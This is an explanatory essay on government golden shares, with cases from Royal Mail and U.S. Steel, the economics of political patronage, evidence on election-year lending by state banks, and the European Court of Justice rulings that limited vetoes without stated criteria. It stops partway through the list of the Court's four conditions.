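# Who decides when a government uses a golden share: political discretion, capture and AI developers

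## What a golden share is and who can exercise it

A golden share is a special share, or an equivalent right in a company's charter or in law, that lets a government block certain decisions of a company it does not own. The government's financial stake can be tiny, often a single share with a face value of £1. British governments popularised golden shares in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's ministers sold state companies to private investors but wanted a say in their future. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), traces their spread from Britain to France, Belgium, Portugal, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. EU court rulings then pushed most European governments to give them up. Golden shares returned in 2025, when the British government obtained one in Royal Mail and the US government obtained one in U.S. Steel.

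The rights attached to a golden share matter more than the share itself. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), an economics consultancy's study for the European Commission, uses the wider term "special rights" for any arrangement that gives a public authority more influence over a privatised company than ordinary company law would. Italy, Spain and Portugal wrote such rights into their privatisation laws, so they needed no share. Some of these rights control who may own the company, for example by capping any one investor's holding. Others affect how it is managed, through a veto over mergers or asset sales, or a right to appoint directors.

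A veto has no effect until its holder decides to use it. The holder may be a minister, a whole cabinet, a fund or a president. The legal terms often set out in detail which decisions need consent but give very little guidance on how the holder should choose.

### Royal Mail and five kinds of state power

The British government has had almost every kind of control over Royal Mail, the country's main postal company. It floated the company on the stock market in 2013. EP Group, a Czech company controlled by the businessman Daniel Křetínský, agreed to buy Royal Mail's parent in 2024. The government received its golden share when the takeover went through, which Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) dates to April 2025.

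Under EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024), the Business Secretary holds one £1 share, which carries no dividend and no vote at general meetings. Royal Mail needs the holder's written consent before it moves its headquarters or centre of operations out of the United Kingdom, restructures itself so as to shift its tax residence abroad, or changes the terms of the share. If Royal Mail's board reasonably concludes, on independent advice, that new British taxes treat the company unfairly and do it serious harm, the need for consent lapses and the company may redeem the share. Madders (2024), the postal services minister, told Parliament that the arrangement would otherwise be permanent, whoever owned the company, and would give the government no part in its day-to-day running. The minister therefore cannot use the share to set stamp prices or keep a delivery office open.

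Unlike a golden share, an ordinary equity stake brings votes and dividends in proportion to the money invested. The UK government kept just under 30% of Royal Mail at the 2013 flotation (UK Government, *Royal Mail sale of shares report to Parliament*) and raised £750 million by selling half of that stake in June 2015 (UK Government, *Government sells 15% of shares in Royal Mail at 500p per share*, 2015). Governments often keep such stakes. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, found that the state was still the largest ultimate owner of about a third of supposedly privatised firms.

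The United States has recently started buying stakes in companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts federal stakes in 40 companies, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take 50% of every "systemically important" AI company and pay the proceeds out to Americans each year. The bill would make the government a large owner of these companies, whereas a golden share gives it a veto but no profits.

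A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes in a British company can always block changes to its articles of association, the company's basic rules, because those changes need 75% of the votes cast. This is called a blocking stake. The government's holding in Royal Mail was large enough to be one in 2013, but not after the June 2015 sale. A blocking stake is expensive and can block any resolution that needs 75% of the votes, whereas the £1 golden share requires no further investment and covers only a short list of subjects.

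Investment screening, the review of acquisitions on security grounds, applies only when there is a transaction. On 19 December 2024, three days after the government announced EP Group's deed, a different minister approved the takeover under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The UK Government's *Acquisition of International Distribution Services plc by EP UK Bidco Limited* (2024) records the condition that Royal Mail must continue to provide services that support national security. In the United States, a committee of government agencies known as CFIUS reviews foreign acquisitions.

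A government can regulate a company without holding a share in it or waiting for it to be sold. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets delivery targets for Royal Mail whoever owns it, and fined the company £5.6 million for missing them in 2022–23. Royal Mail knows the targets in advance and can see how it missed them.

Governments treat golden shares, screening and regulation as partial substitutes, so a government without a golden share may still have many other ways to block a company's decisions. ECGI, drawing on work by the political scientist Benjamin Werner, notes that France gave up its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine when it could rely on screening instead, and that Britain gave up its golden shares in water and electricity companies where regulators already had control.

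### Discretion, capture and conditional consent

Discretion here means the holder's freedom to decide without fixed criteria, published reasons or review. It is separate from the number of decisions a veto covers: the Royal Mail share covers very few, but the agreed terms contain no test for granting or refusing consent, no duty to explain and no deadline. Oxera expects a special right to weigh more heavily on a company when it has to ask permission first, when no stated conditions limit the authority, and when it cannot challenge a refusal in court, and the first two apply to Royal Mail.

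British screening has somewhat more structure. The minister acts under a statute, although *UK national security and investment control regime*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, notes that the Act does not define "national security". A company can seek judicial review, but the court examines only whether the decision was lawful and does not remake it on the merits. In July 2025 the High Court upheld an order that made a Chinese-owned buyer unwind its purchase of a British semiconductor company. This was the second challenge to such an order, according to Ashurst's *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order*.

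Wide discretion invites abuse, including political capture, in which an officeholder uses power over a firm for electoral, personal or partisan ends. In *The Nippon-U. S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans*, Heifetz, a former US national security official, argues that Joe Biden's decision to block Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and Donald Trump's early promise to do the same, catered to the steelworkers' union leadership and to an image of American manufacturing strength. Heifetz sees no real security risk in the deal. Biden had cited one, though, and an outsider can rarely prove a president's motive.

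In regulatory capture, the firm instead gains influence over the officials meant to check it. Managers may want a state veto over takeovers because it protects their own position. In 2025 Austal, Australia's largest defence exporter, set up what ECGI calls a "self-imposed golden share". It gave the Australian government information and veto rights over Austal's shipbuilding subsidiary, plus an option to buy if control of the company changed. ECGI interprets this as a defence against unwanted bidders. The arrangement isn't evidence that Austal has captured any officials, but a holder that gets used to protecting a company from bidders could start protecting its managers from criticism, which would resemble regulatory capture.

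Conditional consent means agreeing not to veto in exchange for something else. It lets the holder direct a company as well as block it, because the holder can ask for things that no law entitles a government to demand. EP Group's promises on Royal Mail went far beyond the location of the head office. They included keeping the Royal Mail name, recognising two unions, aiming for net zero emissions by 2040, and listing in London if the company ever returned to the stock market. The deed describes these promises as freely and voluntarily given, after discussions with the government. But EP Group signed it while it still needed security clearance from another minister in the same government, which gave it an obvious reason to be generous. Nothing public shows that anyone traded the promises for clearance, and the deed expressly leaves the government's other powers untouched.

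A government's leverage can also come from outside the company. Pure Lithium, a battery startup, refused the Trump administration's demand for control in 2026. DeHaven (2026), in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*, observes that refusing is harder when Washington holds a permit the company needs or money it has been promised. Intel had been promised money. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated*, the $8.9 billion behind the government's stake in Intel consisted of $5.7 billion in remaining grants under the CHIPS Act, a semiconductor subsidy law, and $3.2 billion from a separate federal chip programme.

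### The kinds of holder

The table lists six kinds of holder. It covers both golden shares and similar powers, because the question of who decides is the same for all of them. Italy's "golden power", for example, is a statutory screening power that replaced the country's older special rights. Forbes Italia's *Golden power, non solo difesa ed energia* (2026) describes how the power extends to mergers well outside defence and energy.

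| Kind of holder | Real instance | Who appoints and removes the holder | Who can question a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister acting under statute | The UK's Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who screened the Royal Mail takeover | The prime minister | Parliament; the courts, on lawfulness only |
| Cabinet acting by decree | Italy's Council of Ministers, using the golden power | The president appoints it; either house of parliament can bring it down | Parliament; the administrative courts |
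| Regional government | Lower Saxony, with a blocking stake in Volkswagen | The state parliament elects and can replace the premier | The state parliament; the courts, on company-law grounds |
| State-linked fund | Chinese funds with 1% stakes in internet companies | The state bodies behind the fund | Those same bodies, internally |
| Independent trustee | The three trustees who held the US government's controlling stake in the insurer AIG after its 2008 rescue | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York | Congress, in hearings; the courts, under trust law |
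| Head of state personally | Donald Trump, at U.S. Steel | Voters, every four years; Congress, by impeachment | Congress; the courts only rarely |

The Royal Mail share does not fit neatly into any row, because the Business Secretary is a minister but exercises a shareholder's right under the company's own articles. In one week of December 2024, one minister published a formal order about Royal Mail under an Act of Parliament, with a stated ground and a known route to court, while another secured a permanent veto with no stated ground and no known route to court. The holder of the U.S. Steel share depends on who wins elections, since the charter requires Trump's consent, by name, while he is president and the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time (Spotlight PA, 2025).

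### Why the holder's identity matters

Two people with the same veto over the same company may use it differently, partly because they expect to hold it for different lengths of time. In August 2022 the Business Secretary opened a security review of a shareholder's plan to buy more of Royal Mail. The government cleared the purchase on 31 October, less than ten weeks later, but the minister had already changed. The UK Government's *Government to take no further action* (2022) refers to the minister who opened the review as the "previous Business Secretary". A permanent veto will pass through many ministers. Each gets the credit for a popular refusal straight away, while the harm, such as investors staying away, tends to come under a successor.

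Elections strengthen this temptation, and the relevant voters depend on who exercises the share. A national minister answers to the whole country, while a regional government answers to the voters who live near the factories. A trustee answers to no voters, which removes the temptation but also leaves the public with no direct way to object. When Madders announced the Royal Mail commitments to Parliament, he contrasted them with a previous government "happy to accept decline". Ministers of every party say such things, but the remark shows the kind of political reward that a deal like this offers the person who makes it.

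The Royal Mail share gives the Business Secretary no more information than any shareholder gets by law. The deed also requires an annual compliance report, but only for five years, while the veto has no end date. The Business Secretary's department may also ask for an outside monitor. EP Group would propose one from a list of approved accountancy firms and pay for it, and the department would have to agree to the choice. The monitor would owe the minister a duty of care, which is a real safeguard, but the minister would still depend on a firm proposed and paid by EP Group for much of the information about the company.

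A holder that depends on the company for facts is easier to lobby, because the company can present its argument along with the facts. Lobbying is probably also easier when a single minister or president decides, since a cabinet may include a finance minister and a defence minister who want different things and must both be persuaded. These points rest on reasoning about incentives. Direct comparisons of different holders are scarce, and Oxera classifies special rights by what they restrict and how severely, not by who exercises them.

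### Vetoes that nobody records

Counts of formal vetoes understate the influence of golden shareholders because a threatened veto leaves little public record. A company asks the holder privately about a plan, learns or guesses that the holder would block it, and drops it. The holder has made no formal decision, so there is nothing to publish or appeal. A veto with no recorded uses might therefore be irrelevant, or it might be so effective that companies avoid proposing anything the holder would block.

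Anyone relying on the official journal alone would miss the most consequential use of U.S. Steel's golden share in 2025. In September, *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had used the power to halt a planned shutdown at the company's plant in Granite City, Illinois. Two months later, *Trump makes golden share appointments to U.S. Steel* (Miller, 2025) said the president had now "officially invoked" the share. The document behind that report, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), appoints a director and names an official to exercise the consent rights, but does not mention Granite City. The underlying security agreement is not public either, according to the law firm Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS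 Precedents*.

British screening raises a milder version of the same puzzle. HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), another law firm's briefing, found that ministers had issued no further prohibitions since its previous briefing in January 2023. HFW could not tell whether ministers had become more lenient or companies had stopped attempting deals they expected to be blocked.

Occasionally a government removes a veto and its hidden effect becomes visible. Until 1995 the British government held golden shares in the regional electricity companies of England and Wales, which in effect stopped any investor from controlling more than 15% of the votes. Oxera found that within two years after the government gave up those shares, 11 of the 12 companies had merged or had a new owner, usually a foreign one. The shares imposed a fixed cap, a blunter restriction than requiring a minister's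 consent case by case, and other changes in the industry may have encouraged some of the bids. Still, a list of the bids that ministers had formally refused before 1995 would have shown little of the demand for these companies.

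## Why politicians use control of firms for jobs and patronage

A politician who controls a company can use its payroll to win votes. People who owe their jobs to a minister have a reason to support that minister, whether or not the company needs them. This is a form of patronage, which means handing out jobs, loans or contracts in return for political support. The best-known economic model of it is in Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994), which starts from examples of waste in public companies and agencies. Air France and Greece's Olympic Airways had far too many staff, and the Italian state steelmaker ILVA ran plants near Naples that paid workers without ever producing anything. American city agencies typically employed 20 to 30% more people than private contractors did for the same output.

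None of this was secret. Shleifer and Vishny argue that ministers put up with it because they gained from it. It is harder to explain why selling a company would change anything, since a government can pay or pressure a private company too. To explain this, Shleifer and Vishny separate the right to a company's profits ("cash-flow rights") from the right to decide how many people it employs ("control rights"). The distinction matters for golden shares, which give a government some control and almost none of the profits.

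### The bargain between politician and manager

In the model, a politician and a manager, who acts for the shareholders, bargain over L, the number of surplus employees. Each surplus employee earns a wage w and produces nothing. The company makes a profit π before paying them. Private shareholders own a fraction α of the company and the Treasury owns the rest, so α is close to 0 in a state company and close to 1 in a private one.

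The politician can offer the company a subsidy, t. As a part-owner, the Treasury gets some of that subsidy back but also bears some of the surplus wage bill. Its net cost, T, is therefore:

T = αt + (1 − α)wL

The two sides' payoffs are:

Politician: B(L) − C(T) + b

Manager: απ + T − wL − b

B(L) is the monetary value to the politician of the support that surplus jobs bring. C(T) is the political cost of taking T from the Treasury, such as a fight with the finance minister or with taxpayers. The last term, b, is a bribe from the manager to the politician, negative if the politician pays the manager. Shleifer and Vishny assume that C(T) is usually smaller than T, because the politician is spending other people's money. For example, a minister may be willing to spend £10 million of taxpayers' money on votes that they would not spend £10 million of their own money to win.

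The outcome depends on who controls L. If the manager does, the politician has to buy surplus jobs with subsidies, and without a deal there are no surplus jobs and no subsidy. A politician who controls L can add surplus jobs until the shareholders have nothing left. At that point T = wL − απ, so private profits pay for the surplus jobs first and the Treasury covers only the rest.

Politicians control a conventional state company and the Treasury owns its profits, while neither is true of an ordinary private company. In a "corporatised" company, managers make the decisions but the Treasury still owns the profits. A company with a golden share is closest to what Shleifer and Vishny call a regulated firm, where politicians control employment and private shareholders own the profits.

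If nobody can pay bribes, giving managers control reduces surplus employment but raises subsidies, because politicians now have to pay for jobs they could previously order. If politicians keep control while the profits are privatised, surplus employment rises and subsidies fall, because politicians can spend the shareholders' money. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that politicians always prefer to control employment themselves and that, once they do, they would rather the profits belonged to private shareholders than to the Treasury. They cite Sweden, where politicians were content with private ownership because heavy regulation made companies provide social services to their employees.

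### One plant under three arrangements

An example with invented numbers shows who pays when a minister keeps an unneeded plant open. A company earns £50 million a year before counting the losses of one plant, which it wants to close. The plant employs 250 people at £40,000 a year each and sells nothing, so keeping it open costs £10 million a year. The minister values the political support from those jobs at £8 million and counts each pound the Treasury loses as a 50p political loss.

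Under state ownership, keeping the plant open reduces the profit the Treasury receives from £50 million to £40 million, and taxpayers bear the whole £10 million loss. The minister keeps it open because the political benefit is worth £8 million to the minister, while the political harm is equivalent to £5 million.

Now suppose private shareholders own the company and are free to close the plant. They want at least £10 million to keep it open. The minister will go up to £16 million, the point at which the political harm from the subsidy equals the benefit of keeping the plant open. The model's bargaining rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here puts the subsidy halfway between those limits, at £13 million. Taxpayers fund the subsidy, and the shareholders end up £3 million better off than if they had closed the plant.

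In the last arrangement, the company is still private, but the government holds a golden share that lets it veto plant closures. The minister blocks the closure and offers nothing in return. Profit falls to £40 million, and the shareholders bear the full cost.

| Arrangement | Effect on shareholders | Cost to the Treasury | Minister's net gain | If each Treasury pound costs the minister 90p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
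| State ownership | None | £10 million | £3 million | Plant closes |
| Subsidy to a private owner | Gain £3 million | £13 million | £1.5 million | Plant closes |
| Veto share | Lose £10 million | Nothing | £8 million | Plant stays open |

The final column assumes a stricter finance ministry. At 90p in the pound, a state-owned plant brings the minister £9 million of political trouble for £8 million of support. A subsidy also fails, because the minister would offer at most £8.9 million and the shareholders need £10 million. The veto still works because it uses no Treasury money.

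Shleifer and Vishny did not model a golden share, so the veto row is an inference from what they show about regulated firms: a veto over closures makes shareholders pay for political jobs and keeps the cost off the public budget. But with a 25% tax on profits, the Treasury would lose £2.5 million in revenue and the shareholders £7.5 million, although no minister would have to ask parliament for the money. The state may also have borne some of the cost in advance because, as Shleifer and Vishny point out, a government that insists on tight control won't raise much from a privatisation. And shareholders can only pay out of profits. If the rest of the company earned £6 million instead of £50 million, they would abandon the company rather than lose £10 million, and the Treasury would have to find the other £4 million.

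Politicians are especially tempted to seek vetoes over profitable companies. A £13 million subsidy to shareholders who already earn £50 million would look scandalous, so Shleifer and Vishny add a "decency constraint" to their model, which rules out subsidies that would leave a company's owners above some level of wealth. Under that constraint, and without bribes, a sufficiently profitable company that controls its own employment keeps no surplus workers, because the politician has no acceptable subsidy to offer. A minister who wants such a company to keep an unprofitable plant needs some form of control over the company.

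Bribery would change the outcome under the veto share. The jobs are worth £8 million to the minister and cost the shareholders £10 million, so both sides gain if the shareholders pay £9 million for permission to close the plant. Shleifer and Vishny show that with unrestricted bribery, surplus employment is the same whoever owns or controls the company. They aren't defending corruption, which helps in their model only by undoing the damage from political control. They also doubt that such deals would last, because no court will enforce a bribe and the politician can take the money and then make the same demand again. Conditional consent allows a similar trade without cash, in which the holder lets the plant close in return for promises such as new jobs in another constituency.

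### The case for state control

Some economists hold the opposite "social view", that governments take control of companies to correct market failures, in which private owners chasing profit leave society worse off. For example, a private bank may refuse a loan that would revive a poor region because the bank would collect only the interest, while the whole region would benefit from the recovery. Private owners may likewise close a plant without considering the effect on nearby shops and house prices, so a minister who blocks the closure could be serving the public.

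Shleifer and Vishny's model allows for this. They measure the social cost of a surplus job by what the worker could otherwise be doing. That cost is high in a town with plenty of other work, but it may be close to nothing where the alternative is years of unemployment. In that case, the plant in the example would waste much less than its £10 million wage bill. They also note that a politician in the model could want something good for society, such as less pollution. They are pessimistic because they also assume that all politicians gain from patronage is votes taken from rivals.

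*The effects of government ownership on bank lending* (Sapienza, 2004) describes an "agency view" alongside the social and political ones. On this view, governments mean well, but the managers of state companies have weak incentives, so they slack off or look after their own careers. All three views can explain why a state company makes less money than a private one, so poor profits alone don't show that politicians are buying votes. A link between a company's decisions and the election calendar, or a party's local strength, would be stronger evidence, because neither has any obvious connection to market failure or lazy management.

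### Cheap loans and election years

Most of the evidence comes from banks, which can direct money to almost any industry or town. Sapienza studied 85 Italian banks between 1991 and 1995. About half were state-owned, and until 1993 a political committee appointed their chairs and top executives. Sapienza compared the interest rates that state and private banks charged the same company in the same year. When that wasn't possible, the comparison used two companies in the same industry and region with the same credit score and similar sales. The sample contained 6,968 companies.

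State banks charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points lower than private banks did, after adjusting for differences between the banks. This discount fits all three accounts, so Sapienza looked at who received it. Most of the borrowers also had private loans, and on average they used less than 14% of the credit private banks had offered them. They weren't short of finance, which counts against the idea that state banks were rescuing companies that private lenders had neglected. Bigger companies also got bigger discounts. Discounts were larger in southern Italy, but this is weak evidence for any one account, because the south was both poorer and more accustomed to patronage.

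Sapienza's sharpest test compared the party affiliation of the chairs of 36 state banks with election results in each province. A bank charged lower interest rates where its chair's party was stronger. Among banks under the national government, one linked to the Christian Democrats charged 0.125 percentage points less in Avellino, where the party won about half the vote, than in Bolzano, where it won far less. Neither the social nor the agency view readily explains that pattern. But a typical increase in party strength (one standard deviation) lowered rates by 0.02 to 0.035 points, so party strength can account for only a little of the overall discount. The rest may reflect other kinds of favouritism, weak management, or social aims that Sapienza couldn't measure.

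Dinc (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, looked for the same behaviour across 36 countries from 1994 to 2000, starting from the ten largest banks in each. Dinc classified a bank as government-owned if the state controlled at least 20% of it. In emerging markets, government-owned banks increased their lending relative to private banks by about 11% of their total loans in years when the country elected its head of government. The estimates imply that more than half of this gap came from private banks lending less in those years. The result was weaker in some alternative samples.

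Dinc found no election effect in developed economies, but measures of institutional quality did not explain the difference, so the result offers limited reassurance about Britain or the United States. Dinc suggests that the test was weaker in rich countries because local governments own many of the state banks there and would care more about local elections than national ones. The data also cover only each bank's total lending, so they can't show who got the extra loans or whether anyone got a job.

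### Jobs in the right place before an election

Evidence from Brazil links loans to jobs more directly. Its national development bank, BNDES, lent to manufacturers on better terms than private banks did, and the president could dismiss its chief executive and board at will. Carvalho (2014), in *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, tracked manufacturers' employment in each state from 1995 to 2005. The main sample had about 1,500 firms, averaging more than 500 workers each. Carvalho compared firms in industries the government had prioritized for BNDES loans with firms in other industries, and states governed by the president's allies with other states.

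Large firms in the priority industries expanded employment by 6.6 to 10% in allied states between one and two years before the governor's re-election race. They did so only where the governor had won narrowly last time and could expect another close contest. Smaller firms and firms outside the priority industries showed no such pattern. BNDES lending to projects in the allied states rose by about 27% over four years around the races. The extra jobs made up 18 to 36% of all the jobs that the large priority firms created over the period, depending on the method.

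These jobs lasted, but the country gained few of them overall. Companies that operated in several states grew more in the allied states and later grew less elsewhere, so their total employment rose only temporarily. Carvalho uses this to test the social view, under which cheap credit should have helped firms grow overall and should have reached smaller firms too. Carvalho also checked whether close races coincided with local slumps, when a well-meaning government might lend more, and found that slumps did not drive the results. Motives remain hard to prove, and the study doesn't estimate how much output the country lost by having factories in the wrong places. Still, it is the strongest evidence here that politicians can use control over credit to get a private company to change its hiring.

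In *The Cost of Political Connections*, Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues (2018) found that French companies whose chief executives had political backgrounds created more jobs and plants in local election years, and closed fewer plants, than other companies did. The pattern was strongest in closely contested areas. The study covers 1987 to 2002, and Schoar (2018) describes its connected executives as former close advisers to ministers. The result held after allowing for company size and past state ownership. These executives helped politicians of other parties as well as their own, and gave more help to mayors with more political clout.

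Bertrand and colleagues found hardly any sign that the companies got extra subsidies or tax breaks in return. Review of Finance's own account, *The Cost of Political Connections*, reports that return on assets fell by 2.2% when a connected executive replaced an unconnected one, compared with companies that swapped one unconnected executive for another. This fall counts against the kinder explanation that elections prompt lazy or short-sighted managers to make good investments they had been putting off. Schoar suspects that the executives were spending shareholders' money to improve their own standing among the political elite.

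French banks seem to have gained more in return for helping politicians. Delatte, Matray and Pinardon-Touati (2021), in *Private Credit under Political Influence*, used France's credit register for 2007 to 2017 and found that private banks increased lending to the private sector by 9 to 14% in years when a powerful incumbent faced a contested election. Banks that lent more in those years later won a larger share of the profitable business of lending to local public bodies. The politicians did not own or formally control these banks, but they controlled business that the banks wanted.

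*Do Politicians Affect Firm Outcomes?* (Diegmann, Pohlan and Weber, 2025) reports somewhat similar results for Germany. It links federal politicians and election candidates to German companies and examines what happened after a company's leadership gained a political connection. It also separately compares candidates who narrowly won or missed the last seat on a party's list. Connected firms were less likely to disappear and gradually employed more people, but did not become more productive. They may have survived because they received favours, so this finding is less specific evidence of patronage than the Brazilian or French job patterns.

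### When state lending seems to help

Some evidence also supports the social view. *What Have We Learned About the Brazilian Development Bank?* (Barboza, Pessoa and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 70 papers on BNDES and concluded that the bank's loans generally raise employment, particularly when smaller companies receive them. Two of the review's four authors worked at the bank, which is a reason for some caution. But the conclusion is compatible with Carvalho's results, which concern large firms. A public bank can relieve a credit shortage among small companies while giving large ones loans in exchange for jobs where politicians want them.

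Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied Brazil's state-owned commercial banks. The government unexpectedly had them lend more because a few banks dominated the market. Private banks responded by cutting their rates, most of all for smaller firms, and employment grew at a relatively low cost per job. This is close to what the social view predicts. Sapienza had also found that Italian state banks exploited weak local competition less than private banks did. But the Brazilian policy also led companies that relied on government banks to take on much more debt and default more often.

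A government bank can therefore correct a market failure and buy votes in the same year. The results of Sapienza, Dinc and Carvalho are hard to explain without politics, because the lending or hiring follows party strength or election dates. They don't establish that state control does more harm than good. Knowing that there is a good public reason for a golden share's veto doesn't help much in predicting how its holder will use it shortly before an election.

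### What carries over to a bare veto

None of these studies measures how a golden share affects jobs. BNDES could offer a company cheap loans, and the French executives could decide to keep a plant open, but a golden shareholder can only veto decisions. Carvalho's 6.6 to 10% should therefore not be used as a forecast for companies with a golden share. Still, the evidence shows that politicians have used several kinds of influence over companies around elections, so it is reasonable to expect some of them to use a veto in the same way.

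How easily politicians could use a golden share to protect jobs depends on what its veto covers. A veto over plant closures affects jobs directly and fits the model's regulated firm well. Trump's reported use of the U.S. Steel share at Granite City and the protection of Volkswagen's plants are examples. The Royal Mail share doesn't cover closures, so a minister could protect a delivery office only by waiting until the company wanted to move its headquarters abroad, then demanding that the office stay open in return for consent. The minister could extract only about as much as that consent was worth to the company. If moving would save £5 million a year, the company wouldn't accept job commitments that cost £6 million a year.

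Even a veto over closures can only preserve existing jobs. The holder can't order a new factory or choose whom the company hires, so a bare veto is a weaker tool for ordinary patronage than state ownership. But the holder also avoids one of the main restraints on ownership and subsidies, the finance ministry's objection to paying for them.

Blocking one closure may move the job losses elsewhere. If a company has to save £10 million and can't close the plant its golden shareholder protects, it may cut staff at a plant the share doesn't cover. Counting only the jobs at the protected plant would then overstate what the veto achieved. This is an inference from the Brazilian firms, which grew in allied states and held back elsewhere. Those firms were responding to loans, and they mostly relocated future growth rather than firing people.

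A golden share may add little where ministers and executives have personal ties and already do each other favours. French politicians, for example, got fewer plant closures in election years without holding any veto. A golden share should make more difference when managers are hostile or foreign owners have no local connections. Delatte and colleagues' study of banks suggests that politicians can trade anything a company wants, so they could also trade their consent under a golden share.

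The temptation depends on who holds the share, because B(L), the value of jobs to the politician, varies between holders. Shleifer and Vishny expect that value to rise when politicians compete by promising jobs, and to approach zero for a perfectly secure dictator, who would prefer kickbacks. In both Brazil and France, the job effects were strongest around close contests. By the same logic, a closure veto would be most open to abuse if its holder faced a tight election among voters near the plant, as a regional premier might, or a president who needs to win the plant's state. A trustee who doesn't face voters may still care what the appointing politician wants if reappointment depends on it.

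A direct test would compare planned closures at companies with and without golden shares, before and after elections. The data would not include plans that companies dropped after a private warning. Companies can also time their requests, for instance by waiting until after an election to propose an unpopular closure.

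## How the European Court of Justice limited vetoes without stated criteria

Most European governments gave up their golden shares under pressure from the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Court ruled against vetoes that ministers could use for almost any reason, though it did not ban golden shares altogether. It objected that investors could not know in advance what a minister would allow and that judges had no standard for checking the decision.

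These rulings rest on the free movement of capital, a basic rule of the EU's single market. The EU treaties prohibit all restrictions on capital moving between member states, or between a member state and the rest of the world. Buying shares counts as a movement of capital, whether the buyer wants influence over the company or only a financial return. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can take a government to the Court for breaking the rule, even if no investor has complained.

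### Why equal treatment was not enough

In *Commission v France* (2002), the European Court of Justice held that a rule restricts capital under the treaty if it makes shares harder to buy or discourages investors in other member states from trying, even if it treats domestic and foreign buyers alike. The case concerned France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which gave a minister a veto over large shareholdings. France had argued that the veto did not interfere with movement between countries because it applied equally to French and foreign buyers.

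Suppose an Italian pension fund wants to buy 15% of a French company and needs a minister's permission. The fund can't find out what the minister will accept, so it keeps its money in Italy. A French fund might also give up, but only the Italian fund's decision stops capital from crossing a border.

This reasoning partly solves the problem of vetoes that leave no record, because the Commission can challenge a power without showing that anyone has used it. In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice examined Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies even though Belgium had told the Commission in 1998 that it had never exercised them.

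The advocate general, who gives the European Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules, would have allowed governments more freedom than the judges did. The *Opinion of Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Járabo Colomer* (2001) concluded that golden shares did not in themselves break EU law. On this view, a state could organise the ownership of strategic companies as it liked, provided it did not discriminate against citizens of other EU countries. This view had some support in the treaty, which contains a promise not to prejudice national systems of property ownership. The judges answered that this promise did not exempt those systems from the treaty's fundamental rules.

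Adolff's *Turn of the Tide* (2002) points out that the judges settled a sensitive question while the Commission, the European Parliament and national governments were deadlocked over legislation on it. This is a reasonable democratic complaint, although the same governments had signed a treaty that banned "all restrictions".

### France lost and Belgium won

The Court decided the French and Belgian cases on 4 June 2002. Both governments said they needed a veto to protect energy supplies in a crisis, and the Court accepted that aim. The cases differed in how much freedom each minister had to use the veto.

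France had set up the Elf golden share by decree in December 1993. Anyone whose holding passed 10%, 20% or a third of Elf's shares or votes needed approval from the Minister for Economic Affairs. The minister could also oppose the sale of four subsidiaries, including Elf-Gabon and Elf-Congo, or their use as security for a loan. France argued that in a serious crisis it would have to requisition Elf's crude oil abroad, and could do so only if Elf's decision-making centre stayed in France. But the decree referred only to protecting the national interest, so the minister could use these powers outside an oil emergency, and investors had "no indication whatever" of when they would get approval.

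Belgium held golden shares in SNTC, which owned pipelines, and in the gas company Distrigaz. Each company had to notify the energy minister before it sold, pledged or changed the use of important infrastructure, but it did not need permission. The minister had 21 days to object. Two government representatives also sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a board decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days.

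| | France: Elf-Aquitaine | Belgium: SNTC and Distrigaz |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Minister for Economic Affairs | Minister responsible for energy |
| Stated grounds | The national interest | The national interest in energy; energy policy guidelines |
| Before or after | Approval before a shareholding passed a threshold; a right to oppose sales of subsidiaries | Notice before asset sales, with a right to object; annulment after board decisions |
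| Time limit | None mentioned in the judgment | 21 days for assets; four plus eight working days for board decisions |
| Reasons | No duty mentioned in the judgment | A formal statement of facts and law |
| Court review | None mentioned in the judgment | Belgium's Conseil d'État could suspend or annul the decision |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The European Court of Justice counted it in Belgium's favour that the company could go ahead unless the minister stepped in. But this cannot fully explain why the Court treated Belgium and France differently, because France's power over the four subsidiaries was also a right to oppose that required no prior approval. The Court struck down the French power because nothing limited the minister's grounds for using it.

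Belgium's criteria were not very precise either. The minister could object on "considering" that a transaction harmed the national interest in the energy sector. This is narrower than the French wording but still leaves plenty of room for judgment. The European Court of Justice also gave weight to the short list of assets and the strict deadlines. It accepted that the minister had to give reasons and face judicial review, largely because Belgium said so and the Commission did not contradict it. Belgium may therefore have won partly because of how the Commission argued the case.

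The Commission also failed to convince the Court that Belgium could have protected its energy supplies with a lighter measure, such as long-term supply planning, licences, or precise standards for energy companies. The Court doubted that planning or licences alone would allow a quick response, and thought that detailed standards might restrict companies more than an occasional veto. Companies would have to follow such standards every day, while a minister with a veto could interfere only when someone wanted to sell an asset such as a pipeline.

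### The four conditions

Together, the two judgments set four conditions for a government that wants to keep a veto over a private company:

1. The veto must serve a legitimate public interest. A government that relies on public security must point to "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society", and it cannot decide alone what public security covers.
2. The criteria for using the veto must be objective and non-discriminatory, and the companies concerned must know them in advance.
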